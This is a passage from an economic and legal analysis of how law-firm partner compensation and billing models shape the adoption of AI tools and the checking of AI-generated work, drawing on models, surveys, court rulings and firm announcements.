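Fixing an error is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8 to the worker, and multiplying by the 35% chance of an error gives 2.8. A small amount of checking is worthwhile for the worker only if their verification reliability is above about 0.18. For the institution, the figure corresponding to 2.8 is about 6.6, and checking costs it only 0.3. Once the worker has delegated, the institution would therefore want some checking from anyone with a reliability above about 0.02.

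A worker with a reliability of 0.1 would catch 17% of the AI's errors even with maximum effort. This worker delegates the task to the AI and checks nothing. Delegating saves the worker 2.5 in effort but lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, a loss of 1.4 to the worker, for a net gain of 1.1. The institution values the saved effort at only 0.75 and loses 2.6 from the extra failures, so it is 1.85 worse off than if the worker had done the task by hand.

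The worker knows how often the AI fails and still decides that checking isn't worth the effort, so the result doesn't depend on laziness or misplaced trust in the tool. In an extension of the model, Huang and colleagues find that workers who overestimate the AI delegate even more.

A better tool can also make the institution worse off. Suppose a faster worker, with an efficiency of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.1, does the task by hand when the AI succeeds 65% of the time. By the same calculation, this worker switches to unchecked delegation if the AI improves to 70%. The worker gains 0.3, but the institution loses 1 because the improved AI is still less accurate than the worker.

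### What a reward for checking changes

One remedy in the paper is to pay workers for the checking itself. Huang and colleagues try a reward of 0.2 for maximum effort, with proportionally less for lower effort. At an efficiency of 0.5, the reward lowers the reliability at which a worker starts to check from about 0.18 to 0.14. The table shows the effect for three workers. The institution's results are compared with having the task done by hand, after subtracting the reward.

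| Verification reliability | Errors caught at full effort | Effort without reward | Effort with reward | Institution without reward | Institution with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 17% | 0 | 0 | −1.85 | −1.85 |
| 0.35 | 41% | 0.57 | 0.81 | −0.15 | +0.12 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.87 | +0.59 | +0.77 |

The reward helps most in the middle row. This worker already checks, but too little for the institution to benefit from the AI, and a small payment is enough to change that. The worker in the top row doesn't respond, because they would start checking only for a reward above 0.44. Even if this worker checked with maximum effort, the institution would be 1.06 worse off than with manual work, before paying any reward. The institution would do better to train someone this bad at spotting errors, or not use the AI for the task.

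The institution could instead give the worker a larger share of the benefit from success, which is closer to how partners are paid. If it transfers 1 unit, the starting point for checking falls only from 0.18 to 0.16. The transfer also costs the institution at least 0.65 per delegated task on average, because the worker receives it whenever the AI happens to be right. The reward for checking never costs more than 0.2. On these numbers, rewarding checking is the cheaper way to get more of it.

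But the reward works only if the firm can observe how much effort went into the check. It can record that a junior spent two hours on a memo or clicked on every citation, but it can't easily tell whether the junior was paying attention. If it pays for logged hours, Holmström and Milgrom's argument applies again, and juniors may log more hours without reading more carefully. A contract that fined reviewers for approving defective work would avoid this problem, but someone would have to find the defects.

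### How far the model applies to partners

Huang and colleagues chose their default numbers to make these effects visible. The thresholds of 0.18 and 0.02 therefore illustrate a gap between what a worker and an institution want, but do not measure its size in any real firm. The tenfold mismatch in the 50-partner example also comes from chosen numbers.

The paper applies the model to real data, but the data come from radiology. They cover one clinician who read 38 cases with and without help from AI. The clinician got every diagnosis right in 45% of cases alone and 39% with AI, and the AI alone did so in 37%. The clinician took about a third less time with AI. With its parameters set from these data, the model predicts that the clinician would choose to work without AI. Huang and colleagues present this as an illustration of how to use the model, not as a test of it.

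The paper's model also has one worker, one task and one institution, whereas a law firm has a partner who decides how much checking to pay for, a junior who does it and other partners who share the cost. Treating the partner as the worker and the firm as the institution is a reasonable analogy, but it isn't in the paper, which has no data on pay.

Finally, the model takes the worker's loss from failure as given. In the example, the worker with a reliability of 0.1 would start checking if the stakes rose from 14 to about 22.4, and would go back to doing the task by hand if they rose much above 25. For a partner, the stakes include lost clients, court penalties and higher insurance premiums. Revenue-based pay would therefore do less harm where those losses are large and fall on the partner responsible.

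## The view that fees and liability already reward checking

Defenders of the existing model think partners already have good reason to check AI output. Clients who pay by the hour also pay for the time spent checking, partners' future income depends on the firm's reputation, and courts, regulators and clients can punish careless work. Support for this view comes mostly from professional rules, court rulings and economic theory, and none of it compares how much partners check under different pay systems.

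### What 15 hours of checking earn

In the earlier example, AI cuts a matter from 100 associate hours to 40. If associates then spend 15 hours checking the output, billed at $600 an hour, the fee rises by $9,000. Those hours cost the firm $3,000, so its profit rises by $6,000. Under a fixed fee, the same 15 hours add no revenue, so profit falls by $3,000.

| What the client pays for the 15 hours | Change in fee | Change in firm's profit | Partner at 20% of collections | Partner at 30% of profit |
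|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | +$9,000 | +$6,000 | +$1,800 | +$1,800 |
| Five of them | +$3,000 | $0 | +$600 | $0 |
| None, or a fixed fee | $0 | −$3,000 | $0 | −$900 |

The firm bills an associate's hour at three times what it costs the firm, so it breaks even on checking when the client pays for a third of the hours. This holds only if the associates have time to spare.

Checking also lets a firm recover some of the fees it loses by using AI. With 15 hours of checking, the fee falls from $60,000 to $33,000 instead of $24,000. Joshua Yuvaraj, a legal scholar, thinks checking could use up most of the time AI saves. In what he calls the verification-value paradox, gains in efficiency "will be met by a correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify" the output (quoted in Law Journal Newsletters, 2026). eDiscovery Today's *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2026) reports that he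 sees the time, skill and ethical attention that checking takes as the bottleneck in serious legal work.

In the example, checking would have to take 60 hours, more than the drafting now takes, to cancel the saving. That seems too long for routine work, and Yuvaraj's argument allows for light checking of low-stakes tasks. But if he is right about core legal work, partners who bill by the hour lose little by adopting AI for it, which would weaken the first view.

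However, hourly billing pays for time rather than for errors found, so it removes a reason to skip checking but gives nobody a reason to do it well.

### Whether clients will pay for it

Some clients already doubt they are getting their share of the savings from AI. In a survey cited in ComplexDiscovery's *We wanted smarter legal tech but instead got an expensive dependency*, 58% said law firms had not adjusted their prices to reflect the efficiencies of generative AI. Explicit AI discounts began to appear in tenders for legal work during 2026, according to Thomson Reuters research cited in Colliander's Swedish news article *Krävde AI-rabatt på advokatnotan* (2026).

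A discount alone needn't make checking unprofitable. If the client takes 20% off the hourly rate, the 15 hours of checking still bring in $7,200 and cost $3,000. A client that refuses to pay for checking at all does more to weaken the incentive to check, because the firm is then in the same position as on a fixed fee.

The main US guidance on billing for AI-assisted work is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued in July 2024. Under the opinion, lawyers who bill by the hour may charge for the time they spend instructing an AI tool and reviewing its draft, but not for the time the tool saved. In the example, the firm could bill 55 hours but not 100. Lawyers also may not charge a client for learning to use a tool they will use regularly for other clients, so general training remains overhead.

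Under the opinion, how much checking lawyers must do depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not have to read them all if the lawyer has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate. This gives firms a reason to test their tools, since good results can reduce the checking they need to do later.

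The committee was stricter about fixed fees. If AI makes the work much faster, it may be unreasonable for a lawyer to charge the same flat fee as before. Josten (2025), in *Is ABA Formal Opinion 512 off the mark?*, accepted the limits on hourly fees but called the limits on flat fees "potentially troubling". LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* similarly faults the opinion on fees while praising its safeguards. A firm that had to lower its $60,000 fee would have less money to pay for checking, although it could cite the checking to justify keeping the fee. The opinion does not bind lawyers, as Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* points out.

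A federal appeals court has since ruled on AI and billed hours. In *Flux Drive Inc. v. Rong* (McHugh, 2026), decided on 30 October, the Tenth Circuit upheld fee awards to an Illinois couple and their partnership, whom Flux Drive and other companies had accused of conspiring to steal trade secrets. The trial court had dismissed the claims against them because it lacked jurisdiction, and a Colorado statute then required the plaintiffs to pay the defendants' legal fees. The first award was $114,663, and the total came to about $183,000, according to Law360's *10th Circ. Backs Fee Award In Trade Secret Fight*.

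Flux Drive argued that the bill should have been lower because the defence lawyers had used AI. The defendants replied that the lawyers had checked all the AI-assisted research. By Colliander's account, the three judges unanimously held that Flux Drive had the burden of proving that the bill was inflated and had offered no proof that the use of AI made the hours unreasonable. They accepted that AI can reduce the hours a case needs, and therefore the fee, but noted that ethics rules require lawyers to verify the cases they cite.

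The ruling helps firms defend the hours they spend checking. But it concerned what one side had to pay towards the other side's legal fees, and a firm's own client can still negotiate a contract that excludes payment for checking.

### Why partners might protect the firm's name

Economists have argued that professional firms are so often partnerships because professional work is hard to judge. In *A Theory of Partnerships* (2002), a draft of work they published in 2005, Levin and Tadelis argued that partners who share profits are choosier about whom they hire, which reassures clients who can't judge quality themselves.

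Under equal shares, Hill and Marsh each earn $800,000. Suppose a candidate would add $600,000 to the firm's profit before pay and could earn $400,000 elsewhere. A company would hire the candidate for $400,000 and keep $200,000. But if Hill and Marsh admitted the candidate as a third equal partner, each of the three would get about $733,000. Hill and Marsh would therefore refuse anyone who added less than $800,000.

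In the model, a firm's quality is the average ability of its members. Clients observe that quality with probability μ, and otherwise pay the price *p* that they expect the firm's work to be worth. A company keeps hiring until the last person's contribution to revenue equals the outside wage *w*:

μ*a* + (1 − μ)*p* = *w*

Here *a* is that person's ability. When μ is low, a weak hire barely reduces the price, so the company lowers its standards. A partnership uses the same rule but replaces *w* with the average partner's share of profit, which is higher than *w* in any profitable firm.

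In the table's example, ability is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the outside wage is 40 and fixed costs are 10 per potential worker. Profit is also measured per potential worker, after subtracting what the firm's members could earn elsewhere.

| Chance that clients observe quality | Lowest ability hired by company | Lowest ability hired by partnership | Company's profit | Partnership's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
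| 100% | 40 | 55 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| 80% | 33 | 50 | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 20 | 37 | 6.0 | 7.9 |

The partnership turns away people worth hiring when clients can always judge quality. But if clients can judge it only half the time, the company's standards fall so far that the partnership makes more profit than the company.

The theory is less reassuring about AI. A new partner takes a share of the profit, but an AI tool or a salaried junior doesn't. Partners keep whatever the tool earns above its cost, so profit-sharing gives them no special reason to be choosy about it. That is an inference, since Levin and Tadelis model whom a firm hires, not how carefully its members work. They also leave out how firms build a reputation over time.

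In the model, as in real lockstep firms, the best partners may leave if they can earn more elsewhere. A firm that ties pay to personal revenue may keep them but weaken its partners' shared interest in quality.

A simpler argument is that a scandal would cost partners future income. Suppose a partner earns $1.9 million a year, has ten years left at the firm, and would lose 5% of that income every year after a scandal, or $950,000 in total. In the earlier 50-partner example, skipping a check saved the partner in charge $600. Skipping it would pay only if it raised the chance of a scandal by less than about 1 in 1,600. For a partner with two years left, the threshold is about 1 in 320, so partners close to retirement have less reason to be careful.

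Most mistakes in routine memos probably don't cause scandals on that scale. The argument is more persuasive for prominent cases and for persistent carelessness that colleagues could spot. *Profit Sharing and Monitoring in Partnerships* (Huddart and Liang, 2005) describes monitoring as one way for partnerships to reduce shirking, along with keeping the firm small. But monitoring takes time, and each partner may leave it to the others.

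### What courts and regulators require

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a document filed in a US federal trial court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, it has a proper basis in law and fact. A judge can penalise a lawyer who breaks the rule and must normally hold their firm jointly responsible. The penalty may not exceed what is needed to deter others from doing the same.

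From the start of 2027, the Tenth Circuit will require lawyers, and people who represent themselves, to certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation they cite, according to Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. If they don't comply, the court can disregard the affected argument, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or impose financial penalties.

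Even a small fine can make checking citations worthwhile. In the earlier calculation, a document with twenty AI-generated citations had a 33% chance of containing a false one. Checking all twenty takes an associate half an hour, which costs the firm $100. If the fine is $1,000, as in a Tenth Circuit case described in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026), the check pays for itself if the court catches false citations at least about a third of the time. The court also referred that lawyer to disciplinary authorities, which may matter more than the fine.

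*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) makes the general claim that lawyers now check AI-generated briefs because failing to check costs more than checking. It cites sanctions and court orders, which show that penalties exist but not how many lawyers check. More encouragingly, Damien Charlotin, who tracks court cases involving invented citations, found that such cases fell worldwide in 2026. According to Henderson, he attributes the fall to greater awareness and better AI models. Penalties may therefore explain only part of it.

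Lawyers' duties also extend to work they don't do themselves. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.1, which states adapt into their own rules, partners must make reasonable efforts to ensure the firm has measures to keep its lawyers within the professional rules. Lawyers who directly supervise others have a similar duty towards them. Rule 5.3 extends these duties to help from people who aren't lawyers, and Opinion 512 applies both rules to AI. Under the opinion, managers should set clear policies on AI use, and supervisors should make sure staff are trained and follow them.

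Under the Solicitors Regulation Authority's code of conduct, solicitors in England who supervise others remain accountable for the work and must supervise it effectively. A firm's managers, including its partners, share responsibility for the firm's compliance. A partner therefore can't avoid responsibility for the firm's systems simply by having no part in a particular matter.

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that false AI output is a foreseeable engineering risk rather than a random glitch, and that ethics guidance since 2024 has weakened lawyers' excuse that they didn't know how the tools work. But a lawyer found in breach may still avoid a penalty. Law360 Pulse's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge in a Delaware case found three lawyers in breach over AI-generated citations but fined only two, sparing a local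 lawyer who had received the document at the last minute.

### Who pays when a client sues

A client who loses money because of careless advice can sue for malpractice. In a general partnership, every partner is personally liable for the firm's debts, including those caused by a colleague's mistake, so partners have a strong reason to watch each other. But many large firms are now limited liability partnerships (LLPs), which generally protect partners' personal assets from claims over a colleague's negligence.

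Suppose a 50-partner firm owes a client $60 million and has $10 million of insurance and $20 million of its own assets. In a general partnership with equal shares, each partner loses a $400,000 share of the firm's assets and owes another $600,000 personally. In an LLP, a partner who had nothing to do with the work loses only the $400,000. The partner who gave the advice can still be personally liable, so the LLP mainly weakens partners' incentive to watch their colleagues.

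Insurance weakens the whole firm's incentive to check. In the earlier 50-partner example, a $3,000 check removed a 1% chance of an uninsured $500,000 loss. If the firm instead has insurance and pays only the first $100,000, the check saves it an expected $1,000, which is less than the check costs. The check would again be worth its cost if a claim raised the firm's later premiums by a total of more than $200,000. The effect of insurance depends on how much insurers raise premiums after a claim, and on whether the firm charges the increase to the partner responsible or to everyone.

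Insurers can also refuse to cover AI errors. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. Those policies don't usually cover professional mistakes, so the exclusions matter little for legal malpractice. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, has drafted a much broader exclusion that extends to some professional liability policies. If malpractice insurers widely adopted such wording, partners would have more reason to check AI output or avoid using it, but injured clients might find it harder to recover their losses.

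English firms have more protection because their regulator requires them to carry insurance on minimum terms, with at least £3 million of cover per claim for an LLP, and limits what insurers may exclude. An insurer therefore can't simply add an AI exclusion to the compulsory cover, but it can still charge more or ask how the firm supervises its use of AI.

### Errors that nobody notices

Liability deters careless work only when someone discovers the mistake. Judges and opposing lawyers have reason to look up the citations in a court filing, but nobody has the same reason to search a private memo for an omission like the notice clause in the manufacturer's case.

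Suppose 1% of unchecked memos contain an error that would cost the client $500,000, and one in five of these errors leads to a successful claim. A $3,000 check that catches them saves the client an average of $5,000 per memo, but saves the firm only $1,000, even if it is uninsured. A firm on a fixed fee would skip the check unless professional duty or concern for the client outweighed the $2,000 it would lose by checking.

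Hourly billing is most useful here, because the firm gets paid for checking whether or not anyone would have found the mistake. A client who pays for the 15 hours in the earlier example adds $6,000 to the firm's profit even if the check finds nothing. If the client switches to a fixed fee to share in the savings from AI, the firm no longer earns extra for checking, and the client may have no way to tell whether the firm still does it.

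## Has partner pay changed which AI tools firms use?

Firms that sell hours have bought plenty of AI, although the simplest version of the first view predicts that they would buy little. The evidence better fits a more careful version, which predicts that partners will use AI mainly where it doesn't shrink the bill, and that lawyers who don't sell hours will use it more. But this evidence comes from surveys, interviews and firms' announcements, and none of it compares firms that pay their partners differently.

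### More spending under the same billing system

Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (January 2026) uses the financial results of 184 US firms. The average firm spent 9.7% more on technology in 2025 than in 2024, and its profit rose by 13%. Clients still paid about 90% of legal fees at standard hourly rates, according to data from Legal Tracker, Thomson Reuters' software for corporate legal departments.

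Hourly billing did not stop firms from spending more on technology, but their fees grew almost as fast. Billing rates rose by 7.3% and hours by 1.9%, so the value of the work grew by about 9.3%. A firm that spent 5% of its fees on technology in 2024 would have spent 5.02% in 2025. Technology spending also covers much besides AI. Thomson Reuters sells some of this technology, so it has an interest in calling the spending an "arms race".

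It was also an easy year for firms to try AI. Thomson Reuters attributes the extra demand to tariffs, trade wars and upheaval in US regulation. When clients bring in more work than a firm can handle, a partner can resell the hours that AI saves and loses nothing. The first view predicts more resistance when work is scarce. Thomson Reuters expected demand to start shrinking by the middle of 2026, but revenue rose 12.4% in the first half of the year on record rate increases, according to Law360 Pulse's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half Of 2026* (2026). Firms have therefore not yet had to choose between using AI and protecting scarce billable hours.

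Unpaid work may also have reduced the conflict. Firms collect only 85.6% of the value of associates' time on average, according to Thomson Reuters, so AI could remove about 14% of associates' hours without reducing the fees a firm collects. That covers only the low end of the 10 to 30% savings that the Bucerius Center and Simon-Kucher estimated. Even 14% is an overestimate, because some of the shortfall comes from clients who don't pay their bills, which AI can't fix.

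### Large firms are ahead, and small firms haven't changed their prices

*Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* (Blake, 2026) reports that 28% of US firms with at least 20 lawyers have fully implemented generative AI across several practice areas, up from 11% a year earlier. Among firms with at least 150 lawyers, the share rose from 23% to 56%. The figures come from Best Lawyers, which released them alongside its annual ranking of law firms, and firms that want to rank well may be tempted to describe themselves as modern.

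Large firms tend to have more associates per partner, and therefore more hours to lose. If lost hours were the main obstacle, large firms should adopt AI more slowly than small ones. But they also have more money and technical staff, and these differences could easily hide an effect of pay. Smaller firms often have no IT department, and in a survey by Clio, which sells practice-management and AI software to law firms, they said the hardest part of setting up specialised AI was finding time to explore it, according to Law360's *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says*.

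Many small firms have adopted AI without changing how they charge. In a survey reported in Clio's *Small Law Firms Lag Larger Peers on Using AI to Grow Revenue*, 71% of solo practitioners and 75% of small firms used AI, but 86% of the solos and 78% of the small firms had made no pricing changes. The share without pricing changes was 51% among mid-sized firms and 46% among the largest. So a firm can start using AI without first giving up hourly billing.

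Solo practitioners keep all the profit from their own work, which makes them the extreme case of revenue-based pay. A solo who bills by the hour and saves ten hours at $300 loses the whole $3,000 unless other work fills the time. Yet 71% of solo practitioners use AI, which counts against the simple version of the first view but not the more careful version, since they may use it for marketing, administration and other work they can't bill.

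Small firms also choose different tools. Most solos and small firms rely on general-purpose consumer products instead of legal AI, according to Clio. Cost and lack of time seem more likely reasons than partner pay. The choice could still affect checking, because a general-purpose tool may not link each citation to its source the way some legal products do.

The survey covered nearly 3,000 legal professionals, of whom 1,202 were Clio customers. Clio has a commercial interest in AI: it recommends that firms combine AI with flat fees, and it owns a legal AI company that it bought for $1 billion. Even so, only 32% of solo practitioners and 31% of small firms reported higher revenue from AI, according to the North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026).

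Clio's more recent Legal Trends Report has much more favorable results. In it, 64% of people at firms that use AI reported a positive effect on revenue, up from 36% in 2025. Clio also found that the average lawyer recorded 28% of an eight-hour day as billable in 2016 and 39% in 2025. It projects 42% for 2026, or about 14 more minutes a day than in 2025.

If AI caused those extra minutes, it's helping lawyers bill more hours, and partners who sell hours have less to fear from it. But most of the rise since 2016 came before generative AI was in wide use, and the 2026 figure is a projection. Clio also reports that firms using its AI earn 8.1% more per lawyer than comparable firms, or about $1,800 a month, but this may be because busy, growing firms are more likely to buy the product.

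The evidence on whether firms are moving away from hourly billing is mixed. Clio describes hourly billing as declining across the industry. But Ambrogi (2026), in *Reports of the Billable Hour's Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds*, reports that the software and payments company 8am found that small and midsized firms billing only by the hour outnumber those billing only flat fees by nearly five to one, and that flat fees became less common over the past year. Both companies sell to the firms they study, and each covers a different part of the market. If 8am is right, AI spread among smaller firms in a year when their pricing moved slightly away from flat fees, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

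### What ten large firms expected

Interviews with ten large US firms by the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession help to explain why firms that sell hours would buy AI. Every interviewee expected lawyers to become far more productive, yet none of the firms planned to employ fewer of them. One firm had just hired its largest ever class of associates. One interviewee thought staffing would stay the same until a new generation of lawyers took over.

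No firm planned to charge clients directly for AI. One interviewee expected the added value to be "captured/built into higher rates". Rates would not have to rise much. A firm with 1,000 lawyers who each bill 1,700 hours a year could recover $10 million by adding about $6 to every hourly rate, or 1% on a rate of $600. Firms that bill by the hour can therefore easily pay for an AI system, even though partners may lose fees when they use it.

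All of the firms were also developing fixed fees and similar ways of charging, but none thought it could yet estimate well enough how much work a matter would involve. Half would consider taking on lower-margin work, which they now leave to smaller firms and other providers, if AI made it efficient enough. These plans fit the theory reasonably well, because a firm that expects to replace lost hours with new work has less reason to resist the tool.

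About a third of the firms had at least some standard methods for particular kinds of case. The study predicts that firms will govern AI through these methods, with lawyers reviewing, testing and approving specific software for each kind of work. That would be real oversight, but the study doesn't measure how many firms do it or how well.

Ten anonymous interviews can't show that pay caused any of this. That would require comparing the use of AI at firms that pay partners differently. All ten firms came from the same small group, all were already testing AI, and the published study doesn't link their answers to their pay systems. In the 2020 survey of US partners, only 1% described their firm as pure lockstep. If the same share of large firms were pure lockstep, a random sample of ten would have about a 10% chance of including one.

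A sample that happened to include two lockstep firms would hardly be better. If six of the ten firms adopted AI quickly, both lockstep firms would be among them by luck one time in three (6/10 × 5/9), so that result would be weak evidence that lockstep pay speeds adoption.

The interviewees were also managers describing what they expected their firms to do, and a partner who avoids AI on a lucrative matter is unlikely to tell their managers. The interviews are good evidence of how managers at large firms reconcile AI with hourly billing, but only weak evidence of what other partners do.

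### Kirkland spends cash and A&O Shearman spends time

One of the Harvard interviewees said that $10 million for AI was "not really that much money". Kirkland & Ellis later announced, in May 2026, that it would spend $500 million of its revenue over three to four years on its own AI platform, starting with $100 million in 2026 (Scarcella, 2026, *Law firm Kirkland to spend $500 million developing its own AI platform*). The first year's spending is a little under 1% of the firm's 2025 revenue of $10.6 billion.

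A&O Shearman's partners agreed to commit $1.1 billion to its AI strategy over five years, more than 5% of the firm's annual revenue, Harris-Davison (2026) reported in November in *A&O Shearman lawyers ordered to sacrifice billable hours to build AI tools*. Each practice must spend at least 3% of its billable hours building specialised tools. Most of the $1.1 billion is the value of that time, according to Peacock (2026) in *A&O Shearman announces new AI strategy, valued at $1.1bn over five years*.

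| | Kirkland & Ellis | A&O Shearman |
|---|---|---|
| Total commitment | $500 million over three to four years | $1.1 billion over five years |
| Average per year | $125 million to $167 million | $220 million |
| Average as a share of latest annual revenue | 1.2% to 1.6% | 5.9% |
| Main contribution | Money from the firm's revenue | Lawyers' time |
| Lawyers involved | About 250, including about 100 equity partners | Every practice |

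The totals are hard to compare because A&O Shearman has not said how much of its commitment is cash. LawFuel calculates that 3% of the firm's revenue is about $110 million a year, or $555 million over five years. If lawyers' time accounts for at least $555 million of the commitment, at most about $545 million is left for everything else, or $109 million a year. Kirkland plans to spend about that much in 2026, from revenue nearly three times as large.

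Kirkland's spending reduces its equity partners' profit in the short term, according to The Legal AI Index, which summarises reporting by the *Financial Times*. As the firm's owners, these partners share the cost whether or not they use the platform on their own matters, so the spending is better evidence of what the partnership will fund than of how individual partners behave.

A&O Shearman's contribution in hours shows more clearly why pay might matter. Suppose a partner's team bills $5 million a year. Three per cent of its time is worth $150,000 in fees if the team could otherwise have sold it. A partner who gets 20% of collections would protect $30,000 of pay by quietly keeping the team on client work. In a lockstep firm with 100 equal partners, doing the same would protect only $1,500 of the partner's pay. Setting a minimum for every practice makes the work harder to evade, but whether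 partners do it well may depend on how the firm credits the time.

Neither firm has explained that in its public descriptions of its programme. Kirkland & Ellis says senior lawyers and engineers are "devoting thousands of hours" to the work, but its page on the programme, *AI & Innovation*, doesn't cover whether partners get credit for those hours or whether the firm has set aside money for checking the results. The firm also gave no benchmarks for the return it expects, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kirkland's $500 Million AI Gambit Requires a Cast of Hundreds* (2026).

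A&O Shearman has been somewhat more specific about safeguards. Its qualified lawyers remain responsible for all legal advice, and internal committees oversee how the firm deploys AI, according to Chronicle.lu's *A&O Shearman Announces €1bn AI Investment* (2026). The article mentions no separate budget for checking AI work, but the firm may well fund checks from general overhead or bill clients for them.

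Kirkland and A&O Shearman both connect their AI tools to pricing. According to LawFuel's *Kirkland's $500 Million AI Bet Isn't About Speed* (2026), Kirkland's chair, Jon Ballis, says the firm will "lean into" value-based pricing, which ties the fee to what the work is worth to the client. One of Kirkland's first tools, built with the software company Palantir, helps lawyers set up investment funds. Kirkland representatives said the tool could move some of that work from hourly to project-based pricing, according to Private Equity Wire. At A&O Shearman, fixed-fee income has grown 15% in two years, partly because of AI, though most of the firm's fees are still hourly.

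This is some of the better evidence that economics affects which tools firms choose. Kirkland wants a platform that can handle whole assignments, which would eliminate many billable hours. Such a platform makes more sense for a firm that also plans to charge by the project. But this evidence links the choice of tool to fees, and how Kirkland divides its profit among partners may have played no part.

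A&O Shearman has another reason to invest in AI tools, since it sells them to businesses and other law firms. Demand for ContractMatrix, its AI contract service, grew ninefold in a year. A tool that reduces the firm's own hours can therefore earn money from outside customers, which a calculation based only on lost fees would miss. Saunders reports in *Kirkland & Ellis has form for building its own technology* that Kirkland, by contrast, does not let its outside developers sell the technology to rival law firms.

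Once firms have the tools, most of their lawyers seem to use them. In September 2026, 96% of A&O Shearman's partners and 93% of its lawyers used its AI tools. Simmons & Simmons, another London-based firm, launched its own platform in late 2023, and 87% of its fee earners had adopted it within a year. But a partner who asks a tool to summarise one email a month may count as a user, and the figures don't separate billable work from the rest, so they can't show whether partners use AI less on the matters where it would cost them most.

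### Lawyers who earn nothing from extra hours

In-house lawyers are the most useful comparison, because they usually earn a salary and their employer saves money when work takes less time. On the first view, they should adopt AI faster than outside firms. Thomson Reuters reports that corporate legal departments have led their outside firms in using generative AI since 2022. *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) cites an October 2026 report by Everlaw, which sells litigation software, that in-house teams use AI to cut their use of outside lawyers.

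Everlaw benefits if legal departments believe AI can replace outside lawyers. In-house teams also differ from law firms in more than their incentives. They do more routine work, have been under pressure to cut costs, and may get AI tools that the rest of the company has already bought. The gap in adoption supports the view that people adopt AI faster when they gain from saving time, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from pay.

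Clients haven't pushed their law firms very hard to use AI. More than 80% of senior corporate lawyers don't require outside firms to use it, and most clients don't know whether or how their firms do. Thomson Reuters describes a standoff in which clients wait for firms to propose new prices, and firms complain that clients convert every proposal back into an hourly rate. As long as that continues, partners will mostly choose the tools, so their incentives matter more.

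Fixed fees account for 53% of matters in Britain and Ireland and hourly billing for 32%, according to Clio's *Legal AI Use Is Widespread in UK&I, But Integration Challenges Remain* (2026). These figures aren't directly comparable with the 90% of US legal fees billed at hourly rates, because Clio counts a £500 will and a £5 million lawsuit as one matter each, while the US figure counts money and covers mainly large companies.

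If fixed fees encouraged adoption, lawyers in Britain and Ireland should use AI more than similar lawyers in the US. Clio describes AI use as widespread in Britain and Ireland, but it's also widespread among American solos who haven't changed their prices. AI use could also lead firms to charge fixed fees. Clio says firms are changing their prices because AI has reduced the time work takes. If so, a simple comparison of fixed-fee and hourly firms couldn't show whether fixed fees led firms to use AI.

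Firms that work on contingency, taking a share of what the client wins, should have a strong reason to adopt AI. Suppose a firm will receive a third of a $300,000 settlement, or $100,000. The case takes 200 associate hours, which cost the firm $200 each. If AI saves 20% of the hours, the firm saves $8,000 and its fee stays the same. But an error that loses the case costs the firm $100,000. If the case would otherwise be a certain win, the firm is worse off on average when AI raises the chance of losing by more than eight percentage points.

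Contingency firms should therefore adopt AI readily and also check the work that could decide a case. That makes them a good test of whether a firm checks more when it shares the client's loss. The adoption figures above don't separate contingency firms from other firms, so for now this is only a prediction.

New law firms built around AI are a limited test of whether partner pay affects the use of AI tools, because they will use AI heavily whatever effect pay has on established firms. A firm founded to sell AI-assisted work at fixed prices has no existing billable hours to protect, and its owners can choose a pay system that suits the technology. How such a firm checks AI's work would be more informative, because a low fixed price leaves little money for checking. If a contract review costs the client $400 and a lawyer's time costs the firm $200 an hour, two hours of checking use up the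 entire fee. The firm has to keep its checks short, take only work that is easy to check, or test the tool well enough to check only a sample of its output.

### Offering the same tools under both pay systems

To run the missing test, researchers would offer the same AI tools to lockstep partnerships and to partnerships with revenue-based pay. The firms would need to be similar in size and type of work, and each would need both hourly and fixed-fee matters. Researchers could record how often partners used the tools, whether they used them on billable work, and how much time their teams spent checking the output. They could also plant errors in some drafts and count how many the reviewers caught.

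The theory makes fairly clear predictions for such a study. On hourly matters, partners in large lockstep firms should use time-saving tools more than partners paid on collections, because lost fees barely affect a lockstep partner's pay. On fixed-fee matters, partners paid a share of each matter's profit should use AI the most. On the second view, they should also check its work the least. If usage and checking were the same under every pay system, that would be evidence against both views.

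Such a study would have to be large. Suppose partners used the tool on 50% of matters under one pay system and 40% under the other. If every matter were independent, researchers would need roughly 400 matters under each system to detect the difference reliably. But partners at the same firm share training, software and habits. If just 5% of the variation in use came from differences between firms, and each firm supplied 40 matters, the study would need nearly 30 firms with each system. Pure lockstep is now so rare in the US that researchers would have to include modified lockstep or look abroad.

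Researchers also can't assign partners to pay systems at random. Ambitious partners may prefer firms that reward personal revenue, and the same ambition could make them quicker to try AI. It would help to offer the tool to a random half of the partners in each firm and measure how much the offer changed their behaviour. That still wouldn't fully separate the effect of the pay system from the effect of the partners it attracts.

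Researchers could also study firms that change their pay system. Freshfields moved from lockstep to performance-based pay in late 2025, then announced in April 2026 that it would develop legal tools with the AI company Anthropic. Comparing its partners' use of AI before and after the pay change could be useful, especially alongside a similar London firm that kept its old system, but that comparison alone would mix the effect of the new pay system with the effect of the new tools. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare Freshfields partners whose pay changed a lot with colleagues whose pay hardly changed, since both groups would have access to the same software.

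## Does partner pay change how carefully auditors work?

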